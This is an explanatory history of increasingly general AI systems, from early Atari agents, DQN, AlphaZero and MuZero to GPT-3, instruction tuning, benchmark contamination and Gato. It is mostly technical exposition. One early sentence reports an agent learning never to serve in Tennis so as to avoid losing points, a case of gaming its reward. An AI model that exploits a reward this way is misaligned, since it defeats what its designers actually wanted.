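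Early results were modest. Learning agents beat simple baselines, such as repeating one action throughout, in 40 of 55 games. In *Tennis* the best policy was never to serve, which avoided losing any points. One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five training games but much worse on the unseen ones, a gap that testing on the training games alone would not have revealed.

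*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits the platform with encouraging researchers to build more generally competent agents. It also recommends shared evaluation practices, because research groups had been testing their agents in different ways.

### DQN

The early Atari agents relied on hand-designed screen features, such as which colours appeared in which area. DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) used a neural network that learned its own features. The network took the last four screens, shrunk and converted to greyscale, and estimated the value of each joystick action.

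DQN also stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Successive screens in a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would give the network a long run of similar examples. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely without replay.

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games. They used the same network design and the same settings throughout, but trained a separate network for each game. They compared the results with those of a professional games tester on this scale:

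score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play).

If random play earns 100 points, the human tester 1,100 and the agent 850, the agent scores 75%. Mnih and colleagues treated 75% as human-level, and DQN reached it in 29 of the 49 games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) overstates this result by crediting DQN with equalling humans in all 49.

DQN failed completely at *Montezuma's Revenge* and did little better than random play at *Private Eye*. Both games rarely give rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a room full of hazards before scoring anything, and random joystick movements almost never achieve that. Without a first reward, Q-learning has nothing to spread back to earlier actions. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started training from points that human players had reached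 and obtained much better scores in both games. This supports the explanation that rare rewards caused DQN's poor results, although their agent depended on people for the hardest part of the exploration.

It is also unclear how much of DQN's success came from learning its own features. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, identified assumptions in the design of DQN's network and built them into a much simpler linear system, which performed competitively with DQN. Some of DQN's apparent generality may have come from a design that happened to suit Atari screens.

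### AlphaZero

DQN chose each action without looking ahead, which is a serious weakness in chess. AlphaZero combined a neural network with search, which let it look ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess, shogi and Go.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses these to decide which lines of play to examine, where CadiaPlayer had relied on partly random games. Because it looks ahead, the search usually finds better moves than the network would suggest on its own. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

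loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the actual result, z, with the predicted one, v. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match those produced by the search, π. The last term discourages large weights, θ. A better network improves the search, which provides better training examples, so the program can improve from random play without training on any human games.

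AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. It also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 60 of 100 Go games against an earlier DeepMind system. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish and at least 100 million for Deep Blue. The chess match may have favoured AlphaZero somewhat, because each side had a fixed minute per move and Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions.

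Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaZero needed little redesign for a new game. Silver and colleagues reused almost everything, including the settings, apart from a small adjustment for the typical number of legal moves. They still had to supply the rules of each game, and they trained a separate copy for each one, so the chess copy could not play shogi.

### MuZero

AlphaZero's search needed the game's rules to work out the position after each move. Most practical problems don't have such exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules.

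MuZero has three parts, which are trained together. The first converts the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second takes this list and a possible action, then predicts the immediate reward and a new list for what happens next. The third uses a list to predict which moves are promising and how well the game will turn out. By applying the second part repeatedly, MuZero can search several moves ahead without running the real game. Training only requires the lists to support good predictions of rewards, moves and results, so they can leave out details that would be needed to redraw the screen, such as a decorative background.

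MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on the human scale, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous leader. It beat R2D2 in 42 of them. Looking ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari.

One method could now learn both board games and video games without being given the rules. This made the method much more general, but the trained systems were no broader than before because each game still had its own network.

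### Agent57

An agent can have a high median score across games and still fail completely on some of them. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) point out in *Agent57* that earlier agents did extremely well on many Atari games but very poorly on several of the hardest. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games.

Agent57's main improvement was in exploration. It learned a family of policies, or ways of choosing actions, that ranged from mostly exploring to only pursuing points. A separate mechanism adjusted how often the agent used each policy as training went on. The agent could therefore explore heavily to find its first reward, then concentrate on scoring once it knew how.

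This took an enormous amount of training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames, equal to about 47 years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. In *Surround*, its average score was −8.6 after 1 billion frames and +8.8 after 90 billion. A successor, MEME, averaged +9.6 after 200 million frames. At that stage, however, it scored far below the fully trained Agent57 in some other games, such as *Alien*.

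Agent57 was a method that trained a separate player, with its own set of weights, for each of the 57 Atari games. It removed the worst gaps in performance across the set.

### Why a network forgets

When an ordinary neural network learns a new task, it tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. As a result, training an ordinary network on one game, then the next, and so on can't produce one broad system.

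A network with two weights can show how it happens. Suppose the network multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the output should be 1. In task B, both inputs are 1, and the output should be 0.

Training on task A gives w₁ = 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. Training on task B then starts from these weights, which give an output of 1, and this is too high. Task B uses both weights equally, so training lowers them by the same amount, to w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The network now solves task B, but its output on task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The second round of training did not measure the error on task A, so nothing stopped w₁ from changing.

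The network could have solved both tasks perfectly with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Mixing examples of both tasks during training is one way to find such a solution, but it requires keeping data from every earlier task.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy that doesn't require replaying old tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes the weights that matter most for an old task harder to change. During training on task B, it minimises

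L(θ) = L_B(θ) + sum over all weights i of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was for task A, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. The added term pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

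For F, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which roughly measures how quickly the error on task A would grow if a weight moved. In the example, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, which task A doesn't use. EWC therefore holds w₁ in place and lets w₂ move freely. The table compares EWC with plain training and with a penalty that adds the squared changes in both weights to the squared error on task B.

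| Training on task B | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain training | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal springs | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| EWC | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They made several tasks from a standard set of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed order that differed for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every weight equally close to its old value prevented the network from learning the new tasks properly. With EWC, it learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made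 learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

In a harder test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one agent on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each repeatedly. They chose only games that DQN could already play at human level. Each game earned up to 1 point, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several, but still scored less than ten separate DQNs would have. The agent also kept a few separate weights and a separate store of recent experience for each game, so it was not quite a single shared network.

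EWC's likely weakness was its estimate of each weight's importance. When the researchers disturbed weights that were irrelevant according to F, the agent still played worse, so EWC had probably left some important weights unprotected. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review of the field, calls the method promising but its broader applicability unresolved.

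### One agent for 57 Atari games

Training on all the games at the same time avoids forgetting, but the games then compete for influence over the same weights. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) traced much of the difficulty to the size of the rewards. Bigger rewards cause bigger changes to the weights. The average value that their agent learned to expect exceeded 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* but never rose above 15 in *Bowling*, so the network would mostly learn *Crazy Climber*.

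DQN had handled this by clipping every large reward down to 1. But clipping changes the goal of the game, because the agent gains as much from a small reward as from a large one. It also doesn't fully balance the games, because games with frequent rewards still have more influence than games with rare ones.

PopArt rescales the rewards separately for each game. It keeps a running average, μ, of the returns (the total rewards that follow an action) and a measure of how widely they vary, σ. It then trains on

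normalised return = (return − μ) / σ.

Suppose μ is 2,500 and σ is 100 in *Crazy Climber*, while μ is 14 and σ is 2 in *Bowling*. Returns of 2,600 in the first game and 16 in the second both become 1, so they have a similar effect on the network. As the agent improves, μ and σ change, which could distort predictions it has already learned. Each time they change, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in actual points stay the same.

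Hessel and colleagues added PopArt to IMPALA, a system in which many copies of an agent play at once and send their experience to one central learner. During training, the network predicted returns with a separate output for each game but chose actions with one shared policy. In the tests, the agent received no label for the game it was playing.

With clipped rewards, the agent's median score across the 57 games was 110.7% of human performance, compared with 59.7% for IMPALA without PopArt. With the original rewards, the median was 107.0% with PopArt and 0.3% without it. A version with separate outputs but no rescaling did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, so the gain came from the rescaling. PopArt also raised the average score from 58.4% to 72.8% on 30 tasks in a 3D world, which tested skills such as navigation and memory.

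Hessel and colleagues believed that this was the first single agent to pass median human performance on the full Atari set. A single set of weights could play dozens of games well, a breadth that AlphaZero and Agent57 lacked. However, a median score of 110.7% still leaves room for poor play in many of the 57 games.

The effect of joint training is harder to judge. Hessel and colleagues report that their agent outperformed 57 separate DQNs while processing the same total number of frames, but they counted the frames for only one of the 24 copies they trained together to tune the settings. DQN was also an old method by then. Schrittwieser and colleagues list a median score of 231% for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that trained on each game separately with the same number of frames per game. A single network could therefore learn to play all 57 games, but it still played worse than the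 best set of networks trained on one game each.

### One model for speech, images and text

In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained a single network, the MultiModel, on eight tasks far more varied than the 57 Atari games. It transcribed speech, labelled photographs, wrote captions, parsed sentences (worked out their grammatical structure), and translated in both directions between English and German and between English and French.

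Small components at the edges of the network converted text, images and sound into a common format, and a large shared body did most of the processing. All the text tasks used the same text component. A command at the start of the output, such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree", specified the task.

The shared body combined techniques from different branches of AI. It used convolutions, which detect local patterns and had mainly been used for image recognition, and attention, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of the input and came from translation. It also contained groups of small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which were used for each input. Removing attention lowered accuracy on English–French translation from 76% to 72% but did not change accuracy on image labelling.

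Kaiser and colleagues compared training one model on several tasks at once with training a separate model of the same design on each task. The figures are the percentage of output units, such as pieces of words or image labels, that the model got right.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained on all eight | Effect of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labelling | 67% | 66% | Slightly worse |
| English–German translation | 71% | 72% | Slightly better |
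| Speech recognition | 23% | 41% | Much better |
| Parsing | 97% | 98% | Slightly better |

The share of sentences parsed completely correctly rose from 11.7% to 14.5%, a larger gain than it looks because a single mistake makes a whole sentence count as wrong. Parsing had little training data of its own, so the large amounts of text from the translation tasks helped, as expected. More surprisingly, training on only parsing and photographs raised the share to 12.7%. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that even such different tasks may share some useful calculations. They did not report the same comparison for captions or for the other three translation tasks.

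The comparison is somewhat biased toward joint training. The model trained on all eight tasks had 240 experts in each expert layer, while each single-task model had 60, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger network.

The MultiModel also performed well below the best specialized systems. The right label was among its top five predictions for 86% of photographs, against 95% for the leading system. Its English–German translations scored 21.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 26.0. Kaiser and colleagues had spent little time on tuning and expected the gap to narrow. The model also accepted commands only for tasks in its training data. Someone who wanted a summary of an article would have had to collect examples and train the network again.

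## 2018 to 2022: single models that take the task as an instruction

The 2017 MultiModel could follow only the commands used in its training. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers got around this limit by training large networks to predict text. These networks could attempt many tasks that a user described in ordinary words, with no change to their weights. OpenAI's GPT-2 showed this ability weakly in 2019, and GPT-3 showed it far more convincingly in 2020. Google and others then trained language models on large collections of written instructions, which improved their results on types of tasks not included in those collections. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato applied the same approach to games and robots, with less success at transferring skills to new tasks.

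### How predicting text can teach other tasks

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, feeds it an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −(sum over all positions i of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

Here xᵢ is the actual token at position i, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. Each next token in the text serves as the answer, so nobody has to label examples. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (Stanford University panel, 2021) illustrates the prediction with a sentence that begins "I really enjoyed reading your", where "book" should get a higher probability than "coffee".

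Ordinary text is full of places where the next words depend on some other skill. These three examples are invented.

| Text so far | Likely continuation | Skill that helps |
|---|---|---|
| The sign said "Défense de fumer", which is French for | "No smoking" | Translation |
| The tickets were £48 and dinner was £76, so altogether we spent | £124 | Addition |
| A long complaint about a landlord, followed by "TL;DR:" | He kept my deposit and I want it back | Summarising |

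("TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read", which people online write before a summary.)

Suppose one model has learned only that a price tends to follow "we spent", and gives "£124" a probability of 0.001. Its loss on that token is −log 0.001, or about 6.9. A model that can add might give the same token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Training therefore favours weights that let the model add correctly, although nobody has set addition as a task.

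Real web pages contain plenty of such material. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, gives examples from the model's training data in which a writer quotes some French and then explains it, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile [I'm not a fool]".

They also gave a more formal reason to expect that training on one objective could produce many abilities. A translation program estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible translation of a given sentence. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same sentence might need translating, summarising or correcting. Plain language can express the task, input and output in a single sequence, such as an instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French version. A model that predicted the whole sequence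 as well as possible would also predict the French part as well as possible.

This shows that the objective rewards the right abilities, but not that a real network will acquire them. In early experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* takes a view similar to Agüera y Arcas's, and also conjectures that predicting text happened to be about the right difficulty, with abundant free data. That seems plausible, although it leaves open how much knowledge of the world a model could do without.

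### GPT-2: tasks without task-specific training

OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT made pretraining popular in 2018, but as preparation for fine-tuning. Developers trained the pretrained network further on labelled examples of one task, so each task had its own set of weights. Radford and colleagues then tested how well a pretrained model could perform tasks without fine-tuning.

GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion weights. The transformer is a network design from 2017 that relies mainly on attention and can connect words far apart in a text. GPT-2's training text came from about 8 million web pages. To avoid the gibberish that fills much of the web, the researchers used only pages linked to by users of the discussion site Reddit, and only if the link had earned at least three points from other users.

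GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight datasets that test the prediction of text itself. The researchers then tried it on several other kinds of task, with mixed results:

- In reading comprehension, it scored 55 on a scale where people scored 89. This equalled or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions from the same test.
- For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the "TL;DR:" it fell to 15.0.
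- From French to English, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. From English to French it managed only 5.
- It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. (Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, tried 100 of them and claimed 17.)

Radford and colleagues admitted that the model's performance was far from usable. The fall from 21.4 to 15.0 is more interesting than the absolute scores because it shows that a few characters of ordinary text could switch the model to a different task. The translation result surprised the researchers because they had deliberately removed non-English pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40-gigabyte dataset.

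### T5: every task as text in, text out

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, put 24 tasks into a single format. Their model, T5, received text and produced text for every task. A short prefix specified the task, so "translate English to German: That is good." should produce "Das ist gut." To judge whether one sentence followed from another, T5 wrote "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". To rate the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, it wrote the number as text. The researchers rounded the human ratings to the nearest 0.2 and trained T5 to produce strings such as "2.6".

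The largest version of T5, with 11 billion weights, achieved the best results yet on 18 of the 24 tasks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests chosen to be hard for machines and easy for educated people, it scored 88.9, just below the human figure of 89.8. But Raffel and colleagues fine-tuned T5 separately for the tasks, so these results came from many sets of weights. With one format and one method but separately tuned weights, T5 was closer to AlphaZero than to GPT-2.

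Their smaller experiments are more informative about transfer, which means using what a model learned on one task to do better at another. In these experiments, they used a version with 220 million weights and changed one part of the training at a time. GLUE is an easier predecessor of SuperGLUE.

| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English–French (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task from scratch | 66.2 | 53.0 | 39.8 |
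| Pretraining on raw text, then fine-tuning | 83.3 | 71.4 | 39.8 |
| Raw text and all tasks together, no fine-tuning | 81.4 | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| Raw text and all tasks but one, then fine-tuning on that one | 82.0 | 71.7 | 39.8 |

Pretraining on raw text (here, filling in missing words) added 17 or 18 points on the two collections of language tests but didn't improve English–French translation, which already had plenty of training data. This is strong evidence that models learn something from predicting text that helps with other tasks, especially where labelled examples are scarce.

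The bottom row shows a test in which the model was trained on the other tasks first and on the remaining task only during fine-tuning. It adapted well, but no better overall than a model pretrained on raw text alone, so training on the other tasks had not noticeably helped. Training on everything at once without fine-tuning usually did worse, even though the researchers chose the best point in training for each task separately.

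### GPT-3 and in-context learning

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI pretrained it on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested its in-context learning without fine-tuning, by putting the task into the model's input and letting it continue the text. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples.

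"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) compared three conditions: zero-shot, in which the model gets only an instruction; one-shot, which adds one example; and few-shot, which adds as many examples as fit in the input. The model keeps nothing from the examples once they leave its input.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
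| Word analogies from an American college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Adding two four-digit numbers | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Removing symbols inserted between the letters of a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3's trivia result was a record among systems that had to answer from memory, including fine-tuned ones. The average college applicant had scored 57% on the analogies. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat a large, fine-tuned version of BERT.

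Across 42 benchmarks, bigger models did better and gained more from examples. Some abilities, such as arithmetic, depended heavily on size. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, while a smaller version with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

GPT-3 also had odd gaps in its abilities. It did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that a model that processes text only from left to right is at a disadvantage when comparing two passages. They also noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

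GPT-3 was a general-purpose system, but it was not yet standard to call such systems general. More than a year after its release, AI100 still classed all state-of-the-art AI applications as narrow. It reserved "general" for systems with the flexibility of human intelligence, and described transformers as a promising tool for building more general systems.

### Whether the model learns from the examples or recognises the task

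GPT-3 may have learned from the examples how to remove the inserted symbols, or it may have picked up a similar skill in pretraining and used the examples only to identify the task. Brown and colleagues deliberately defined in-context learning to cover both possibilities. They thought the word puzzles suggested real learning from the examples, since the model could barely do them without examples and such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web. But a single example raised its score on the symbol task from 8% to 45%, and that seems too little to teach a task, though enough to clarify one.

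Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out a version of the recognition account. In their theory, a document has a hidden "concept" that holds it together, and a model has to infer the concept in order to predict the document well. At test time it does the same with the examples in its input:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts c of p(output | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt).

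Suppose the prompt pairs France with Paris and Australia with Canberra, then names Turkey. The concept might be "capital city" or "largest city", and the model initially gives them equal probability. The first pair fits both equally well. If the second has a probability of 0.9 under "capital city" and 0.01 under "largest city", the probability of "capital city" rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%. The model will then answer Ankara rather than Istanbul, although the examples contain no information about Turkey.

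To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset whose documents had this kind of structure. Both transformers and an older type of network learned in context after training on it. The experiments also reproduced some quirks of large models, including sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where examples made the answers worse. These results show that the mechanism can work, but not that it accounts for everything GPT-3 did. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, still lists the cause of in-context learning as a question to explore.

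### Instruction tuning

GPT-3 often needed examples because pretraining had taught it to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question. Instruction tuning addresses this by further training a pretrained model on many tasks, each phrased as a request in ordinary language. The model learns to predict the right response. People wrote templates that turned existing datasets into requests. A dataset of film reviews might become "Did this reviewer like the film?", followed by the review, with "yes" or "no" as the target. According to *Resources and Few-shot Learners for In-context Learning in Slavic Languages* (2023), instruction tuning also made in-context learning less expensive because it worked with smaller models.

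In 2021, Google researchers tested whether instruction tuning helps with types of task left out of the tuning. They used a language model with 137 billion weights and 62 datasets sorted into 12 types of task. To test one type, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they removed every dataset of that type and tuned the model on the rest. The tuned model, FLAN, usually beat the untuned version, and it beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Tuning on more types of task generally improved results on the type left out. A model tuned on the same examples without instructions did much worse.

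An international group of researchers released T0 a few weeks after FLAN, starting from a version of T5 with 11 billion weights. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not been tuned on, at about a sixteenth of the size. In FLAN's experiments, tuning harmed performance on unseen types of task in models with 8 billion weights or fewer. The two projects used different starting models and templates, so it is hard to say how large a model has to be before instruction tuning helps.

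Flan-PaLM (2022) scaled this up to 540 billion weights and 1,836 tasks. It beat the untuned PaLM by an average of 9.4 percentage points on benchmarks outside its tuning data. Tuning on 282 tasks had already produced most of the gain. The remaining 1,554 may have been too similar to the others to add much. The 1,836 tasks were also less varied than their number suggests, because they came from only 473 datasets.

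| System | Tasks in its training beyond text prediction | Tasks in the main tests | Same weights for every test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | None | 8 text-prediction datasets and several other tasks | Yes |
| T5 (2019) | 24 | The same 24 | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | None | 42 benchmarks | Yes |
| FLAN (2021) | 62 datasets, minus the type under test | 25 datasets compared with GPT-3 | No, one model per missing type |
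| T0 (2021) | Dozens of datasets | 11 unseen datasets | Yes |
| Flan-PaLM (2022) | 1,836 | Several benchmarks, including MMLU | Yes |

These results are better evidence than the T5 experiments that training on some tasks helps with others. But the pretraining text probably contained examples of all the task types that were left out of tuning, so instruction tuning may largely have made existing abilities easier to use.

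### MMLU and BIG-bench

Older benchmarks seemed too narrow for models that could attempt any task described in words, so researchers assembled much larger ones. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020, has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when given a few examples. Its results varied widely by subject, with 69% on American foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would get about 90%.

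More than 400 researchers contributed 204 tasks to BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game, which appeared in 2022. Many of the tasks were deliberately strange, such as guessing a film from a row of emoji or finding checkmate in one move from a written list of chess moves. In the organisers' tests, larger models scored higher than smaller ones but still did poorly, both in absolute terms and compared with human raters. But in April 2022, PaLM beat the average human rater overall on a selection of 58 tasks, although people still did better on about a third of them.

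Neither benchmark stayed hard for long. Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% on MMLU in October 2022, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. By 2024 the leading models all scored in the high 80s, and MMLU was saturated, meaning that it no longer separated the best systems. Scores had little room to rise, since a later check estimated that about 6% of the questions contained errors. Researchers had also picked out 23 BIG-bench tasks on which early models scored below the average human rater. A harder set replaced these in about early 2025 because top models had near-perfect scores on many of them.

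MMLU measures breadth of subject far better than breadth of task. Its 57 subjects all use the same multiple-choice format, so passing every one would show a great deal of knowledge but not the ability to write an essay or plan a trip. BIG-bench's tasks are much more varied, although they all had to be expressed as text.

### Whether the tests were in the training data

A model trained on a large part of the web may also have been trained on the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. This is a serious objection to all of these scores, because if it happened across dozens of benchmarks, memorization would look like broad ability.

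OpenAI took the problem of test material in training data seriously from early on. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues searched the training data for eight-word runs that also appeared in the tests. On average, 3.2% of the runs in common text-prediction tests turned up, compared with 5.9% in those tests' own official training data. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, removing every overlapping example lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. In the reading test, GPT-2 did about 3 points better on news stories it had already seen, but it could not have seen the questions, because they came out after OpenAI had collected its data.

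Brown and colleagues had meant to remove all the test material they could find from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead made a "clean" version of each benchmark by removing every example that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data, then compared scores on the clean and original versions. The search flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed.

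Looking more closely, they found several different situations:

- In three reading tests, over 90% of the examples were suspect. In every case they inspected, GPT-3 had seen the passage but not the question and answer.
- GPT-3 had seen 132 puzzles from the Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, in a different format. Its score on the clean examples was 2.6% lower.
- In PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 29% of examples were suspect and the clean score was 3 points lower. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, so the suspect examples may just have been easier.
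- Several text-prediction tests were almost entirely in the training data, and the researchers dropped them.

The comparison can mislead if the clean examples happen to be easier than the rest, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A search for matching words will also miss paraphrased or translated questions. The problem persisted with MMLU, whose questions came from material freely available online. BIG-bench's designers put a unique string in its files so that developers could filter them out, but OpenAI found in 2023 that parts of the benchmark had got into GPT-4's training data, and left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

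The best evidence against memorisation comes from tasks with too many possible questions to memorise. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions from their test, and found 17 of the additions and two of the subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. Brown and colleagues also invented the verb "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, and GPT-3 used it in a reasonable sentence about two people play-fighting.

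On this evidence, contamination inflated some scores in this period but doesn't explain the range of tasks that models could do, since they also correctly answered sums that appear nowhere in their training data. It is harder to answer the broader objection that, even if no test question leaked, the training data contained many examples of the same kinds of task. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar task. This is a reason not to treat MMLU or BIG-bench as a measure of the ability to learn, though it doesn't undermine the evidence of breadth.

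### Gato: one network for text, games and a robot arm

The systems described so far worked only with text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to a much more varied mix of tasks. It introduced Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights that captioned photographs, held simple conversations, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers kept Gato small so that it could control the robot in real time.

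The trick was to turn everything into one sequence of tokens:

- Text became whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word or a piece of one.
- Images became a series of square patches, 16 pixels on each side, in reading order.
- Button presses became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, went onto a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers divided this into 1,024 equal steps and numbered them from 32,000 to 33,023, so a value of 0.5 became 32,768.

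In an Atari game, the sequence is a screen, a marker, a button press, the next screen and so on. Gato predicts the button press the way a language model predicts a word. The software then sends the press to the game and adds the new screen to the sequence. Gato was trained with the same loss as a language model, but the loss counted only text and actions, so Gato never learned to predict images. The researchers usually indicated the task by starting the sequence with part of a successful demonstration.

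Gato learned the simulated tasks by imitating recordings of specialist agents that had already mastered them, not by trial and error. One set of weights therefore held the skills of many narrow systems, but researchers still had to train those systems first.

Reed and colleagues counted 604 tasks, of which 596 involved controlling something and eight were collections of text or images. On a scale where random actions score 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato reached at least 50% on more than 450 tasks. This count calls for the same caution as the 57 Atari games, because a single 3D world supplied 254 of the tasks and four versions of one set of simulated physics problems supplied another 110. Gato equalled or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that trained only on Atari did so at 44, so at this size training on a broader range of tasks considerably reduced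 performance.

The researchers had hoped that so much varied training would make new tasks easier to learn. To test this, they kept four tasks out of the training data and then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. They compared it with versions trained on less data.

| New task | Most useful earlier training | Effect of text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
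| Swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart | All the data | None |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All the data, by a small margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Other tasks in the same world were enough | Helpful |
| *Boxing*, on the Atari | None at all | No benefit |

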